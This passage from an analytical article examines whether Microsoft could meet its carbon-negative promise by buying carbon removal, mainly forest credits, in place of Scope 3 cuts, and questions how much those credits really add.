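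The other route is much easier. Microsoft could abandon the Scope 3 target, bring Scope 2 back to near zero with clean-power contracts, and buy enough carbon removal to cover the rest. Even 32 million tonnes a year would cost only about $450 million at April's forest price, or about 0.25% of the $175 billion Microsoft expects to invest in 2026. Buying that much would push the price up, probably by a lot, but the company could easily afford to pay several times as much.

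Microsoft could also buy credits from owners of existing forests, who sell them on short contracts, so it would not have to wait for new trees to grow. It bought several batches of such credits in fiscal 2024. It could therefore put off the decision until quite late in the decade, which may be one reason it felt able to slow its purchases in 2026.

### Whether removal would keep the promise

If Microsoft removed 21 million tonnes and emitted 20 million, it would meet Brad Smith's 2020 definition of carbon negative. A defender could add that the climate responds to the total carbon in the air, so permanently removing a tonne does as much good as never emitting it. Paying for removal on that scale would also help build an industry the world is likely to need.

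But Smith also promised to cut Scope 3 emissions by more than half. Removal was meant for the emissions that remained after that cut and can't replace it. If Microsoft relied on removal instead, it could become carbon negative but would break an equally explicit part of its plan. Taken literally, the workers' request that the company recommit to being carbon negative would still be met. The customers who signed ClimateAction.Tech's letter would probably not be satisfied, since they want cuts to come before removals.

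The kind of removal also matters. Engineered storage that lasts thousands of years has a good claim to cancel emissions from burning gas, but large, late purchases would more likely come from forests. Like the spot certificates Microsoft gave up in 2025, these purchases would be cheap, short contracts with existing suppliers, and it would be hard to show that the money had changed anything.

Some forest credits also come close to paying a landowner not to cut down trees, a practice Smith contrasted with removal in 2020. About 7.8 million tonnes on Microsoft's January list, a tenth of the total, come from "improved forest management", in which owners of existing forests typically cut less timber or cut it later. The trees take up carbon as they grow, so a well-measured credit can represent real removal. But the size of the benefit depends on how much the owner would otherwise have cut, which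 nobody can observe.
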